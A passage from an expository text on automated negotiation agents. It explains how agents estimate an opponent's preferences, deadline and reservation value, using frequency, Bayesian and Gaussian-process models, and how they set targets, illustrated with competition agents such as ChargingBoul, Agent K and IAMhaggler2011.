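Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest that a Bayesian agent could notice an erratic opponent because the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses would stay almost equal. It could then concede late and wait for a good offer. This sign would be unreliable in the two-hypothesis example, because a single offer of a high price with fast delivery is enough to raise agent 1's confidence in one hypothesis to 99%, even if the supplier chose the offer at random. The agent might still notice that its confidence keeps swinging from one hypothesis to the other.

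Scientist, a later frequency model by Tunalı and colleagues, corrects some of these faults. It divides the opponent's offers into blocks and compares one block with the next. An issue gains weight only if it stayed the same while the opponent conceded on other issues, so an opponent who repeats one offer no longer makes the weights more equal. Scientist also raises each count ratio to a power to reduce the differences between values. With a power of 0.5, the supplier's medium delivery would move from 0.25 to 0.50, which happens to be its true value, and the low price would still score 1.

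### How accurate are the estimates?

Chang and Fujita compared their model with three others: the scalable Bayesian model, HardHeaded's frequency model and the value model of another competition agent, CUHKAgent. They recorded the offers of 27 artificial opponents over 5,000 rounds each and gave every model the same recordings. All the opponents conceded on a schedule, with varying amounts of random noise. Chang and Fujita measured accuracy by the correlation between the estimated and true utilities of the possible offers. A correlation of 1 is perfect, 0 is useless, and a negative value means the model tends to get the opponent's preferences backwards.

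| Opponent | Chang and Fujita | Scalable Bayesian | CUHKAgent | HardHeaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes very early | 0.78 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.48 |
| Concedes in a straight line | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Concedes very late | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Opens at 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Opens at 0.9 instead of 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Stops conceding at 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
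| Stops conceding at 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The top row shows how badly a wrong assumption can mislead a model. This opponent's demand has dropped to about 0.2 after a tenth of the negotiation, so nearly all its offers are ones it dislikes. HardHeaded counts those offers as evidence of what the opponent wants. A Bayesian model that assumes the opponent concedes in a straight line makes a similar mistake, because it favors preferences under which these early offers would still be worth a great deal to the opponent.

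Of the two older methods, HardHeaded does better when the opponent concedes in a straight line or stops at 0.3, and the scalable Bayesian model does better when the opponent concedes very late or opens at 0.7. Chang and Fujita's model beats both against every opponent. It uses the same hypotheses and separate updating as the scalable Bayesian model, so most of its advantage over that model probably comes from dropping the concession line.

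Chang and Fujita describe their model as more accurate in most cases, which is true of the final 250 rounds, where it beat CUHKAgent's model against six of the nine types of opponent. Over the whole negotiation, it did so against only three. Against opponents that stopped at a reservation value, it did worse than CUHKAgent's model in every case over the whole negotiation, and in all but one case in the final 250 rounds. Real negotiators usually stop somewhere, so those cases matter more than the opponent that concedes everything in the first few minutes. The strongest argument for the newer model is that it never failed completely, with a lowest correlation of 0.63 over the whole negotiation.

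Those opponents also explain why frequency models can do well in practice. Against opponents that conceded linearly to a utility of zero, HardHeaded's correlation fell from 0.59 overall to 0.30 in the last 250 rounds, as offers that were bad for the opponent accumulated in its counts. Against opponents that stopped conceding at 0.5, it rose from 0.56 to 0.74, because they made no such offers and so kept supplying useful data.

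Five thousand offers is far more than a person would make. Johnson and Gratch (2021), in *Comparing The Accuracy of Frequentist and Bayesian Models in Human-Agent Negotiation*, extended the comparison to human partners, and Kuru and colleagues report that human negotiations usually last ten offers or fewer. Ten offers give HardHeaded nine comparisons per issue, and each option in a five-option issue appears only twice on average. One response is to assume more about the opponent. Keskin and colleagues, whose model Kuru and colleagues describe, assume that people concede in a fairly regular pattern. Their model takes a majority vote over the preference orders that would fit this pattern. Such a model can struggle when a partner is inconsistent.

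Kuru and colleagues tried large language models on the same problem. They gave each model only the opponent's offers and information such as the time limit, and asked for a full set of issue weights and option values. Without special training in negotiation, the language models recovered the preferences better than HardHeaded's method and Scientist in some domains. A language model may have an advantage with so few offers because its training included information about what buyers and employers tend to want, whereas a counting method has only the offers. If so, the advantage should shrink for opponents with unusual preferences.

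### A frequency model at work: ChargingBoul

A rough preference model can be enough for an agent that makes little use of it. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that came second for individual utility in the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, with an average of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. The agent updates a frequency-based estimate of u2 after each offer it receives, but uses the estimate for only one decision, near the end of the negotiation. Shymanski gives no formula for the estimate.

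For most of the negotiation, ChargingBoul picks its offers at random from a narrow band around its aspiration level, partly to make its strategy harder to detect. If it is about to propose something worth less to it than an offer it has already turned down, it instead proposes the best offer it has rejected. This needs no estimate of u2, because an opponent should be willing to accept a deal it proposed.

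ChargingBoul also classifies its opponent's strategy, using the opponent's offers from their previous negotiation. It splits the list of offers in half and counts the distinct offers in each half. If the later half has more, it adds 1 to a score and repeats the process on that half. An opponent that makes the same offer 62 times and then two new ones gets a score of 5, which is high enough for ChargingBoul to class it as Boulware. For opponents with lower scores, ChargingBoul does a similar calculation with its own average utility from the offers, to separate opponents that concede from those that don't.

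ChargingBoul uses the frequency model when a Boulware opponent is close to its final concessions. With a score of 5, that period begins after 31/32 of the time has passed, which matches the 62 repeated offers out of 64. ChargingBoul then lowers its minimum from 0.5 to 0.3. It proposes the best offer it has received if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by the frequency estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. The estimate keeps ChargingBoul from making a large last-minute concession to an opponent that would gain a lot from it.

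If ChargingBoul counts options as HardHeaded does, this check will let through some deals that are very good for the opponent. An option that a Boulware opponent first offers in the last two of 64 rounds gets a value of about 0.03, however much the opponent likes it, so the estimate will tend to be too low for the late offers that the agent is checking.

The competition results don't show how much the frequency model contributed to ChargingBoul's score. The organisers ran an unofficial second tournament after another team fixed a bug in its agent, and ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. It also came first when the organisers removed the agents' learning mechanisms, so it didn't need its record of earlier negotiations to win. In a later evaluation of ANOTO, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, ChargingBoul came tenth with 0.62.

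## Estimating how far the opponent will concede

A good estimate of u2 can show agent 1 that its opponent prefers D to C, but not whether the opponent will ever accept C. That depends on the opponent's limit, which was 0.50 in the seven-offer example. Agent 1 has to predict the opponent's late offers from its early ones. It can either estimate the limit by fitting a curve to the opponent's concessions and extending it to the deadline, or forecast how much the later offers will be worth to agent 1 itself, without estimating the limit.

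### From an asking price to a reservation price

*Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998) proposed the method that the survey by Baarslag and colleagues describes as the oldest and most popular. It applies to haggling over a price, where knowing the opponent's limit is enough to identify the best attainable deal. As in Hindriks and Tykhonov's later method, the buyer updates the probabilities of a list of hypotheses, here about the lowest price the supplier will accept. To do this, the buyer needs a rule that links this reservation price to the supplier's offers. In the paper's example, the buyer knows that suppliers in its trade usually ask 17% more than their reservation price.

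Suppose the reservation price is either $100 or $90, and the buyer considers the two equally likely. The supplier asks for $117, which is 17% above $100 but 30% above $90. The buyer gives this offer a probability of 0.30 if the reservation price is $100, and 0.05 if it is $90. Bayes' rule then gives

P($100 | $117) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.857

The buyer's average estimate rises from $95 to $98.57.

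The weak point is the fixed 17% markup. Suppose the reservation price is $100 and the supplier comes down to $105. That is 17% above $90, so the probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 swap and the odds return to even. One more offer near $105 raises the probability of $90 to 86%. The buyer may then hold out for a price the supplier will never accept, which is usually the more expensive mistake. Zeng and Sycara recognised that the markup would probably shrink during a negotiation and suggested that the buyer could learn this too, but they kept the rule the same throughout their simulations.

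The experiment consisted of 500 simulated negotiations for each of three pairings of agents. The supplier's reservation price lay between 0 and 49 and the buyer's between 50 and 100, so a deal was always possible. Agents that didn't learn changed their price by about 1.5% per round and accepted any offer better than their own reservation price. Agents that learned kept a probability that each whole-number price from 0 to 100 was the other side's reservation price, and made offers between their own reservation price and their estimate of the other side's.

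| Who learns | Average joint utility | Offers exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 |
| Buyer only | 0.15 | 28 |

Joint utility is the buyer's share of the total gain multiplied by the supplier's share. Its maximum is 0.25, when the split is even. In the bottom row's pairing, the buyer earned more for itself than when both sides learned, despite the low joint utility. A split of 82 to 18 in the buyer's favour, for example, has a joint utility of 0.15.

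Zeng and Sycara also offered a proof that a Bayesian learner does at least as well in the long run as an agent that doesn't learn. The proof assumes that the game repeats forever and that neither agent's initial beliefs rule out the other's real strategy. They acknowledged that real negotiations rarely meet these conditions and may finish before the estimate has settled.

### Fitting a concession curve

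A fixed markup takes no account of when the supplier makes an offer. A concession curve does. If the opponent is time-based and opens with its favourite deal, its demand follows

λ2(t) = 1 − c · (t/T2)^k

Here c is the total amount the opponent will concede, so its limit is 1 − c. T2 is the opponent's deadline, and k is the exponent written earlier as 1/γ. The task is to find the values of c, T2 and k that best match the offers so far.

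Hou (2004), in *Predicting agents tactics in automated negotiation*, used non-linear regression to estimate how far an opponent will concede from its previous offers alone. The method starts with a guess at the unknown values and calculates the offers they would have produced. It adds up the squared differences from the real offers, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the total, and repeats this until the total stops falling. The search can get stuck on values that fit better than similar ones but are not the best overall, so the survey recommends starting from several different guesses.

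Hou's agent fits formulas for time-based opponents, opponents that imitate the other side, and opponents whose demands depend on a dwindling resource. The fit indicates which kind it is facing. The agent assumes that the opponent sticks to one kind of tactic throughout. According to Hou's technical report, *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation*, an agent can use the predicted deadline and reservation value to abandon a hopeless negotiation early or to avoid a breakdown in one that could succeed. Hou found that the method produced better deals than the fixed tactics it was compared with.

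### Two opponents that look alike until half time

A curve can fit the early offers closely and still give a badly wrong limit. Suppose time runs from 0 to a known deadline at 1, and the opponent opens by demanding 1. A firm opponent concedes a total of 0.5 · t² by time t, so its limit is 0.50. A soft opponent concedes 0.8 · t^2.678, so its limit is 0.20.

| Time | Firm opponent's demand | Soft opponent's demand |
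|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 0.25 | 0.969 | 0.980 |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.60 | 0.820 | 0.796 |
| 0.75 | 0.719 | 0.630 |
| 0.90 | 0.595 | 0.397 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.200 |

During the first half of the negotiation, the two opponents' demands differ by at most 0.014, and the soft opponent seems tougher for most of that period.

Agent 1 could calculate c and k from two of these demands if it observed them exactly. But it sees only offers, and has to estimate their value to the opponent. Suppose its estimates of the demand have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Fifty estimates from the first half would then typically favour the correct curve by only about 2.2 to 1, even if agent 1 knew that these two curves were the only possibilities.

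When there are few possible deals, agent 1 learns even less. With the seven offers and a deadline of 100 rounds, the firm opponent switches from F to E in round 45 and the soft one in round 47. The firm opponent then switches to D in round 71 and the soft one in round 65. Until round 65, agent 1 has only the two-round difference to tell the opponents apart, and it needs to decide whether to hold out for B or settle for C. If it mistakes the soft opponent for the firm one, it gets 0.80 instead of 0.90. If it makes the opposite mistake, it gets 0.30 instead of 0.80.

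An unknown deadline makes the opponent's limit harder to estimate, because even exact observations of its offers may not determine it. For example, one opponent might concede 0.50 by round 100 with an exponent of 2, and another 0.72 by round 120 with the same exponent. In round n, the first has conceded 0.50 · (n/100)² and the second 0.72 · (n/120)². Both equal 0.00005 · n², so the two opponents make identical demands for 100 rounds. The first then walks away at its limit of 0.50, while the second continues down to 0.28.

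Each possible deadline therefore implies its own reservation price. Sim and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, estimate the reservation price first and calculate the deadline from it, so an error in the price also causes an error in the deadline.

The confusion matters only if agent 1 can stay past round 100. Both candidates predict the same offers up to that round, so agent 1 doesn't need to tell them apart if it has to finish by then. But if it has until round 120, it could wait for a concession that never comes because the opponent has already left.

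### Learning the deadline and the price together

*An adaptive bilateral negotiation model based on Bayesian learning* (Yu, Ren and Zhang, 2013) combined regression with Bayes' rule to estimate the opponent's deadline and reservation price. The buyer draws a rectangle with the seller's possible deadlines along one side and reservation prices along the other, then divides it into cells. Each cell is a hypothesis about where the seller's true deadline and reservation price lie, and the buyer gives all cells equal probability unless it has better information.

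In every round, the buyer picks a random point in each cell and supposes that the seller's curve ends there, at price px and time tx. With the end point given, only the exponent k remains unknown. Taking logarithms of the curve turns it into a straight line:

ln((p0 − pi)/(p0 − px)) = k · ln(ti/tx)

where p0 is the seller's opening price and pi is its price at time ti. The buyer can now calculate the best-fitting k with a single formula instead of a search. It works out the prices that this curve would have produced and measures their correlation with the seller's real prices. The correlation then serves as P(O | h), the probability of the observed offers under that hypothesis, in Bayes' rule. If a cell's latest possible deadline passes and the seller is still there, the buyer drops the cell.

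The buyer calculates the best way to concede for each cell, then averages the results, weighting each by its cell's probability. Yu and colleagues compared this learning buyer with one that kept a randomly chosen concession curve throughout. They ran 100 negotiations for each setting, with deadlines of 20 to 40 rounds and grids of 16, 64, 256 and 400 cells. The learning buyer earned more on average with every grid, and finer grids gave better results. In one negotiation with a seller that conceded in a straight line to a reservation price of $17.82, the agreed price was $22.34 with learning and $48.57 without it.

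The correlation is a poor substitute for a probability. Suppose the opponent is the firm one from the table, and the agent tests a hypothesis with the correct deadline but a total concession of 0.80. With that end point, the formula gives an exponent of about 2.2 halfway to the deadline. The resulting curve implies that the opponent has already conceded 0.17, when it has conceded only 0.125. Correlation misses this difference because it ignores scale and compares only the shapes of the curves, which are so similar that the wrong hypothesis scores 0.999 and the right one scores 1. After 50 rounds of updating, the right hypothesis leads by only about 1.04 to 1. A likelihood that measured the distance between predicted and observed offers would separate the two much better.

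Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong cell can fit better than the right one. They argue that the error should shrink with more updates, and that the buyer only needs an approximate range.

One of their tests suggests that the buyer's success doesn't depend much on finding the right cell. They repeated the experiment with a rectangle of late deadlines and high prices that they say always missed the seller's true values, though under their settings it should have contained them about one time in eight. The learning buyer did worse than with the better rectangle but still beat the buyer that didn't learn. Some of its advantage probably came from conceding later, which helps against any seller that lowers its price on a schedule. A fixed buyer that always conceded late would have been a harder test.

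These methods also assume that both sides agree about which offers are better for whom, as they do over a price. With several issues, agent 1 must estimate u2 before it can place an offer on the opponent's concession curve, and any error in that estimate carries over to the estimated limit. The survey still listed the multi-issue case as an open problem in 2016. *An innovative approach for predicting both negotiation deadline and utility* addresses it with another Bayesian method, which predicts the opponent's deadline and reservation utility.

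### Forecasting the offers instead

The forecasting agent of Williams and colleagues measures the opponent's offers in its own utility, so it doesn't need u2. It extrapolates the resulting series with a Gaussian process, a form of regression that doesn't need a formula for the opponent's strategy.

The first step is to reduce the number of data points. Two programs can exchange thousands of offers in a few minutes, and when there are several issues, a small change in an offer's value to the opponent can be a large change in its value to agent 1, so the raw series fluctuates. Williams and colleagues divided their six-minute negotiations into ten-second windows and kept only the best offer for agent 1 from each, which left at most 36 points. They used the best offer rather than the average because agent 1 could expect to reach agreement on it.

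The Gaussian process treats these points as noisy readings from an unknown curve. It begins with a mean function m(t), the general trend, for which Williams and colleagues used a straight line. A second function, the kernel, describes how the curve departs from this trend. It specifies how closely the departures at two different times are related. Williams and colleagues took theirs from the Matérn family, of which a common member is

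k(t, t′) = s² · (1 + √3 · d/ℓ) · exp(−√3 · d/ℓ)

where d is the time between t and t′. The constant s is the typical size of a departure, and ℓ determines how long one lasts. If offers are above the trend now, the kernel implies that they will probably be above it in the next window too, but it implies almost nothing about a time several multiples of ℓ away.

Let y be the list of received utilities and m the trend's values at the same times. K is the table of kernel values between every pair of observed times, k* is the list of kernel values between those times and a future time t*, and σn is the size of the noise. The predictive mean and variance are

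μ(t*) = m(t*) + k*ᵀ (K + σn² I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(t*) = k(t*, t*) − k*ᵀ (K + σn² I)⁻¹ k*

The mean is the trend plus a weighted sum of the past offers' deviations from it. The variance is s² minus a reduction that is larger when the past offers are more informative about time t*.

As an example with two observations, let the trend be m(t) = 0.20 + 0.60t, with s = 0.10, ℓ = 0.20 and σn = 0.02. The best offer was worth 0.50 to agent 1 at t = 0.4, which is 0.06 above the trend, and 0.58 at t = 0.5, which is 0.08 above. For t* = 0.6, the formula weights the later departure by 0.94 and the earlier one by −0.24, so the correction is 0.94 × 0.08 − 0.24 × 0.06 = 0.06.

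| Future time | Trend | Correction | Predicted utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | +0.02 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | +0.01 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

By the deadline the correction has almost disappeared, so the prediction is little more than an extension of the straight line, and the standard deviation has returned to the agent's initial 0.10. In practice the agent estimates the line and the constants from the data, usually by choosing the values that make the observed series most probable. It makes a new forecast as each window closes, so its prediction for the deadline improves as the deadline approaches.

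That extended line predicts too little when the opponent concedes late. Suppose agent 1 and the firm opponent are splitting a pie, so that whatever the opponent concedes goes to agent 1. A straight line fitted to the first half of the negotiation predicts that agent 1 will be getting 0.23 at the deadline, but the real figure is 0.50. For the soft opponent, the line predicts 0.21 and the real figure is 0.80. An agent that relied on either forecast might settle for far too little.

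Chen, Bou Ammar and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Complex Automated Negotiation using Sparse Pseudo-input Gaussian processes*, found that tough opponents could produce misleadingly low forecasts of this kind. Their agent therefore bases its concessions partly on its own minimum expectations.

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce computing time. An ordinary Gaussian process has to invert the matrix K, which takes work that grows with the cube of the number of points. Their sparse version summarises the series with a small number M of artificial points, whose positions it adjusts to fit the data, so the work of fitting n observations grows with M² · n. With 1,000 observations and 20 artificial points, this reduces the work by a factor of about 2,500. In a test on artificial data, 20 artificial points gave nearly the same predictions as the full method.

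The saving allows much shorter windows, which Chen and colleagues expected to make forecasts more accurate. Shorter windows do show the offers so far in more detail, but halfway through the negotiation the agent still has no observations from the second half. Other forecasting methods, such as the wavelets and splines in the competition agent OMAC, also have to extrapolate over that second half.

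### When the opponent's concessions don't show

The forecast also assumes that agent 1's utility rises whenever the opponent concedes. This is true when they negotiate only over price, but it may not be with several issues. Suppose the opponent in the seven-offer example proposes F, E, D, C and then G, in descending order of its own utility. Agent 1 receives 0.20, 0.45, 0.65, 0.80 and then 0.60. The move from C to G looks like a retreat to agent 1 because its own utility falls, even though the opponent is still conceding.

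If the opponent concedes only on an issue that has no weight for agent 1, the series stays flat no matter how much the opponent concedes. If the two utility functions are unrelated, a small concession may raise or lower u1 almost at random.

Keeping the best offer per window helps if the opponent tries many different offers at each level of demand. As it lowers its demand, more offers become acceptable to it, so the best of them for agent 1 can only improve. But the best offer in a window also depends on how many offers the opponent makes. Suppose it doesn't concede at all and picks offers whose value to agent 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected best is 0.50 with one offer per window and 0.90 with nine. If the opponent speeds up, agent 1 will see a rising trend even though the opponent isn't conceding.

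The series can also understate what is available, because it contains only what the opponent proposes. An opponent with a poor model of u1 might accept C but never offer it. Agent 1 can discover this only by proposing C itself.

### What the offers leave out

Even a perfect fit finds only the opponent's target value, not its reservation value. Zeng and Sycara, and Yu and colleagues, say that their agents learn a reservation price, but this is true only if the seller's offers end at that price. In the seven-offer example, an opponent with the same target but a reservation value of 0.45 instead of 0.30 would make the same offers.

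The difference matters if the opponent might lower its target under pressure. It would gain by accepting B, worth 0.35 to it, at the last moment if its reservation value were 0.30, but not if it were 0.45. The offers set only an upper bound on this value. If agent 1 knows u2, it can infer that a rational opponent's reservation value is no higher than what the worst deal the opponent has proposed is worth to it.

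An opponent that barely concedes until the end is the hardest to predict. With a deadline of 100 rounds, the late conceder from the discounting example (γ = 0.1) proposes F for the first 85 rounds and makes all its concessions in the last 15. Until it starts conceding, its offers look the same as those of an opponent that will never accept anything but F.

Curve fitting has no concessions to fit during this time. The formula of Yu and colleagues is undefined, because it takes the logarithm of the opponent's concession so far, which is zero. A Gaussian process produces a forecast, but a misleading one. The best fit to eighty-five offers worth exactly 0.20 to agent 1 is a flat trend with almost no variation, so the agent may predict 0.20 for the deadline too, with a very small standard deviation.

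Earlier negotiations, if there were any, can supply the missing data. In work that the survey describes, Saha and Sen considered a seller that meets a buyer many times and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer each time. The seller finds prices that the buyer always accepts and prices that it always refuses, tries several in between, and fits a smooth curve to the acceptance rates. The curve estimates how likely the buyer is to accept any price, including prices the seller has never tried.

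When a negotiation covers several issues, there are too many possible deals to test in this way. Oshrat and colleagues used a record of negotiations with people whose preferences they knew, and assumed that anyone who proposes a deal would also accept it. They then used kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded deal over similar ones, to estimate the chance of acceptance for deals that nobody had proposed. Their agent can use such an estimate from the first round, before the opponent has conceded anything, but it has to infer the new opponent's preferences well enough to match that opponent to similar past negotiators.

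## Turning the estimates into a target and a concession schedule

Agent 1 has now estimated u2 and forecast, with a margin of error, how much the opponent's final offer will be worth to it. It still has to decide how much to demand. If it insists on its best guess and the guess is slightly too high, the negotiation fails.

### Asking for less than the forecast

Let z be agent 1's utility from the opponent's last offer. If a Pareto-optimal offer is worth less than z to agent 1, the opponent must prefer it to its own last offer. Otherwise the last offer would be better for agent 1 and at least as good for the opponent, so the other offer wouldn't be Pareto-optimal. An opponent willing to settle for its own last offer should therefore also accept the Pareto-optimal one.

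From this argument de Jonge derives a rule for setting the target. If agent 1 demands β and proposes a Pareto-optimal offer worth β to it, the chance of acceptance is the chance that z turns out to be higher than β:

Pa(β) = P(z > β)

The agent then chooses the β that maximises β · Pa(β), which is what it gets from a deal multiplied by the chance of getting one. If the forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Pa(β) = 1 − Φ((β − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

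Suppose the forecast has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Target β | Pa(β) | β · Pa(β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.565 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The best target is about 0.565, well below the forecast of 0.70. Demanding 0.70 would fail half the time. At the best target, the gain from asking for slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of getting nothing. A more certain forecast allows a higher target, about 0.65 if the standard deviation is 0.02.

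Agent 1 can forecast z without a good estimate of u2, but the rule still needs one because the argument applies only to Pareto-optimal offers. Suppose the opponent's last offer in the seven-offer example is D, so z is 0.65. E and G are both worth less than D to agent 1. The opponent should accept E, which is worth 0.90 to it. But G is worth only 0.50 to the opponent, compared with 0.75 for D, so it may well refuse. If agent 1 misjudges the opponent's priorities and proposes G, it may still fail to get a deal despite asking for less than z.

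### No deal is worth something too

The product β · Pa(β) counts a failed negotiation as worth zero. If agent 1 has a reservation value rv1, it gets that amount when the opponent refuses, so it should maximise

rv1 + (β − rv1) · Pa(β)

With rv1 = 0.30 and the same forecast, the best target rises from about 0.565 to about 0.61. Agent 1 can ask for more because it now risks only the difference between the deal and its reservation value. The higher target raises its expected utility only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.55, because the curve is fairly flat around its peak.

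The correction can matter more when there are few possible deals. None of the seven offers is worth 0.61 to agent 1, so it has to compare the available offers. The table omits A and F because the forecast gives A almost no chance and agent 1 prefers no deal to F.

| Offer | u1 | Chance of acceptance | Expected utility if no deal is worth 0 | Expected utility if no deal is worth 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
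| B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.314 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.127 | 0.379 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.449 | 0.542 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.447 | 0.449 |

With the correction, D is clearly better than E, so agent 1 should set its target at 0.65. Without it, the two are almost tied, and a slightly more pessimistic forecast would lead agent 1 to settle for E.

### One turn of the algorithm

The target is only the end point of the schedule, and agent 1 can recalculate it each time an offer arrives. Suppose the opponent proposes D in round 60 of 100. Agent 1 updates its estimate of u2 and its forecast of z. The forecast now has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so agent 1 sets β1 to 0.65.

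It then recalculates its aspiration level. So that it doesn't reach its target only in the last round, it finishes conceding slightly early, at T − ε:

λ(t) = (α − β1)(1 − (t/(T − ε))^(1/γ)) + β1

From T − ε onwards, λ(t) stays at β1. With α = 1, γ = 0.5 and ε = 5, agent 1's demand in round 60 is

λ(60) = 0.35 × (1 − (60/95)²) + 0.65 = 0.86

Agent 1 demands at least 0.86, and only A and B are worth that much to it. It rejects D, which is worth 0.65 to it, and proposes B because it estimates that the opponent will like B better than A.

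If the forecast stays the same, agent 1 switches to C in round 72. The forecast is too pessimistic, because the opponent will accept C from round 90. Agent 1 would not have accepted D until round 95, so its gradual schedule still gets it 0.80.

The schedule also limits the damage from poor early forecasts. When agent 1 changes its target, its current demand changes by only a fraction of that amount, (t/(T − ε))^(1/γ). The fraction is 4% in round 20 and 40% in round 60, so a target based on only a few offers has little effect on what agent 1 proposes. A larger γ would increase the effect, because agent 1 would make more of its concessions before it had learned much.

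Raising the target can make agent 1 withdraw a concession. If its target had been 0.45 before the update, its demand in round 60 would have been 0.78 and it would have proposed C. With the new target, it goes back to B. The protocol allows this withdrawal once the opponent has answered the earlier offer.

The margin ε should leave time for several exchanges at the target. With ε = 5, agent 1 can propose its final offer in each of the last six rounds. If the deadline is in clock time and the opponent takes up to two seconds to reply, a margin of ten seconds leaves time for about five replies. A larger margin is safer, but agent 1 may miss a better offer later, because it will accept one worth exactly its target as soon as T − ε arrives.

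### Choosing when to accept

Agent 1 could accept any offer worth at least λ(t), or it could follow Faratin and colleagues and accept only an offer worth at least as much to it as the one it is about to make. These rules give different answers when there are gaps between the possible deals. Suppose λ(t) is 0.70 and agent 1 is about to propose C, worth 0.80. If the opponent offers something worth 0.75, agent 1 accepts it under the first rule and rejects it under the second.

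Holding out for C makes sense when there is plenty of time, because agent 1 can usually get the 0.75 later if the opponent refuses. It makes less sense near the deadline. On its last turn, agent 1 has to choose between a certain deal and a proposal that the opponent may refuse. It should accept an incoming offer ω if

u1(ω) ≥ rv1 + (u1(ω′) − rv1) · Pa

where ω′ is its best possible counter-offer and Pa is the chance that the opponent accepts it. If C has an even chance of acceptance and rv1 is 0.30, proposing C is worth 0.55. Agent 1 should then accept an offer worth 0.60, even if its target is 0.65.

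A target calculated for the whole negotiation is a poor test of whether to accept the last offer. An agent may still refuse that offer, for instance to build a reputation for standing firm, but it gives up expected utility in that negotiation.

### Agent K: conceding towards an estimated maximum

Several competition agents combined a forecast with a concession rule before de Jonge's textbook. One was Agent K, which won the first Automated Negotiating Agents Competition in 2010. Its designers had no earlier competitions to learn from and based its decisions on two simple statistics, the mean and spread of its own utility from the opponent's offers (Kawaguchi, Fujita and Ito, 2010, *An Implementation of Negotiating Agents based on Compromising Strategy*).

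Let μ(t) be the mean and σ(t) the standard deviation up to time t, where time runs from 0 to 1. If the offers were spread evenly over an interval, its width would be d(t) = √12 · σ(t). Agent K estimates the most that it can get from the opponent as

emax(t) = μ(t) + (1 − μ(t)) · d(t)

The factor 1 − μ(t) reduces the expected improvement when the offers are already good, since there is then less room above them. Agent K's provisional demand falls from 1 towards this estimate:

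p(t) = 1 − (1 − emax(t)) · t^a

The exponent a increases with the mean, so Agent K concedes later when the opponent's offers are better. Waiting didn't lower the value of an agreement, because the 2010 competition didn't discount late ones.

This rule alone would concede too much to a tough opponent. If every offer were worth almost nothing to Agent K, emax would be very low and its demand would fall almost to zero. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore added a brake. Agent K multiplies its provisional concession, 1 − p(t), by the ratio

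ratio(t) = (d(t) + g(t)) / (1 − p(t))

where g(t) is a minimum concession and the ratio cannot exceed 2.

When the ratio is below 2, multiplying out the formula cancels the provisional concession, and Agent K concedes exactly d(t) + g(t). The brake therefore slows the agent and also makes its final demand depend on how widely the opponent's offers have varied instead of on the estimated maximum. The maximum matters only when the cap applies, which is mostly early in the negotiation.

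Suppose the opponent's offers have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Then d is 0.35 and emax is 0.54. Without the brake, Agent K would demand 0.54 at the deadline. With the brake, and ignoring g, it demands 0.65. If the offers hardly varied, Agent K would concede almost nothing beyond g.

Agent K searches from random starting points for an offer close to its current demand, without estimating u2. It also varies the exponent at random when making offers, so its proposals fluctuate early on, but uses a fixed exponent when deciding whether to accept.

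Even then, its acceptance is partly random. For an offer worth x, it calculates

P = t⁵/5 + (x − emax(t)) + (x − target(t))

and accepts with probability P, where target(t) is the demand after the brake. It treats anything up to 0.1 as zero, because even a small chance of acceptance adds up over many repetitions. The cut-off doesn't remove this problem entirely. At t = 0.95, with the estimates above, Agent K accepts an offer worth 0.60 with a probability of about 0.16. Twenty such offers give a 97% chance that it will accept one of them, even though it is still demanding 0.65.

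The 2010 competition had seven agents and three scenarios, with a time limit and zero utility for both sides if they failed to agree. Agent K averaged 0.765, compared with 0.611 for the runner-up. It won mainly by being consistent, coming first in a travel negotiation with seven issues and second in the other two scenarios. The runner-up scored a perfect 1.000 in one scenario but only 0.250 in the travel negotiation.

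### IAMhaggler2011: choosing a time and a demand

IAMhaggler2011, the agent that Williams and colleagues designed, uses the whole forecast distribution from its Gaussian process. Let z_t be the utility of the opponent's offer at time t. In the notation used here for discounting, the agent chooses

t* = argmax δ^t · E[z_t^r], over the remaining times t

u* = argmax u^r · P(z_t* ≥ u), over all utilities u from 0 to 1

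It calculates both by trying values in steps of 0.01. With r = 1, the second line is the same product as β · Pa(β), applied to the chosen time instead of the deadline. Like the uncorrected rule, it values no deal at zero, which was correct in Williams and colleagues' tests.

The parameter r sets the agent's attitude to risk. A value above 1 gives high utilities disproportionate weight, so the agent takes more risk to get them. With a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, u* is about 0.565 for r = 1 but 0.67 for r = 4, a demand with only a 62% chance of success.

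A high r also makes the agent more patient, because the formula raises the utility, but not the discount, to the power r. In Williams and colleagues' discounted tests, a deal at the deadline was worth 37% of the same deal at the start. At that discount rate, an agent certain of getting 0.50 now or 0.60 later would wait up to 18% of the negotiation for the better deal with r = 1, and up to 73% with r = 4.

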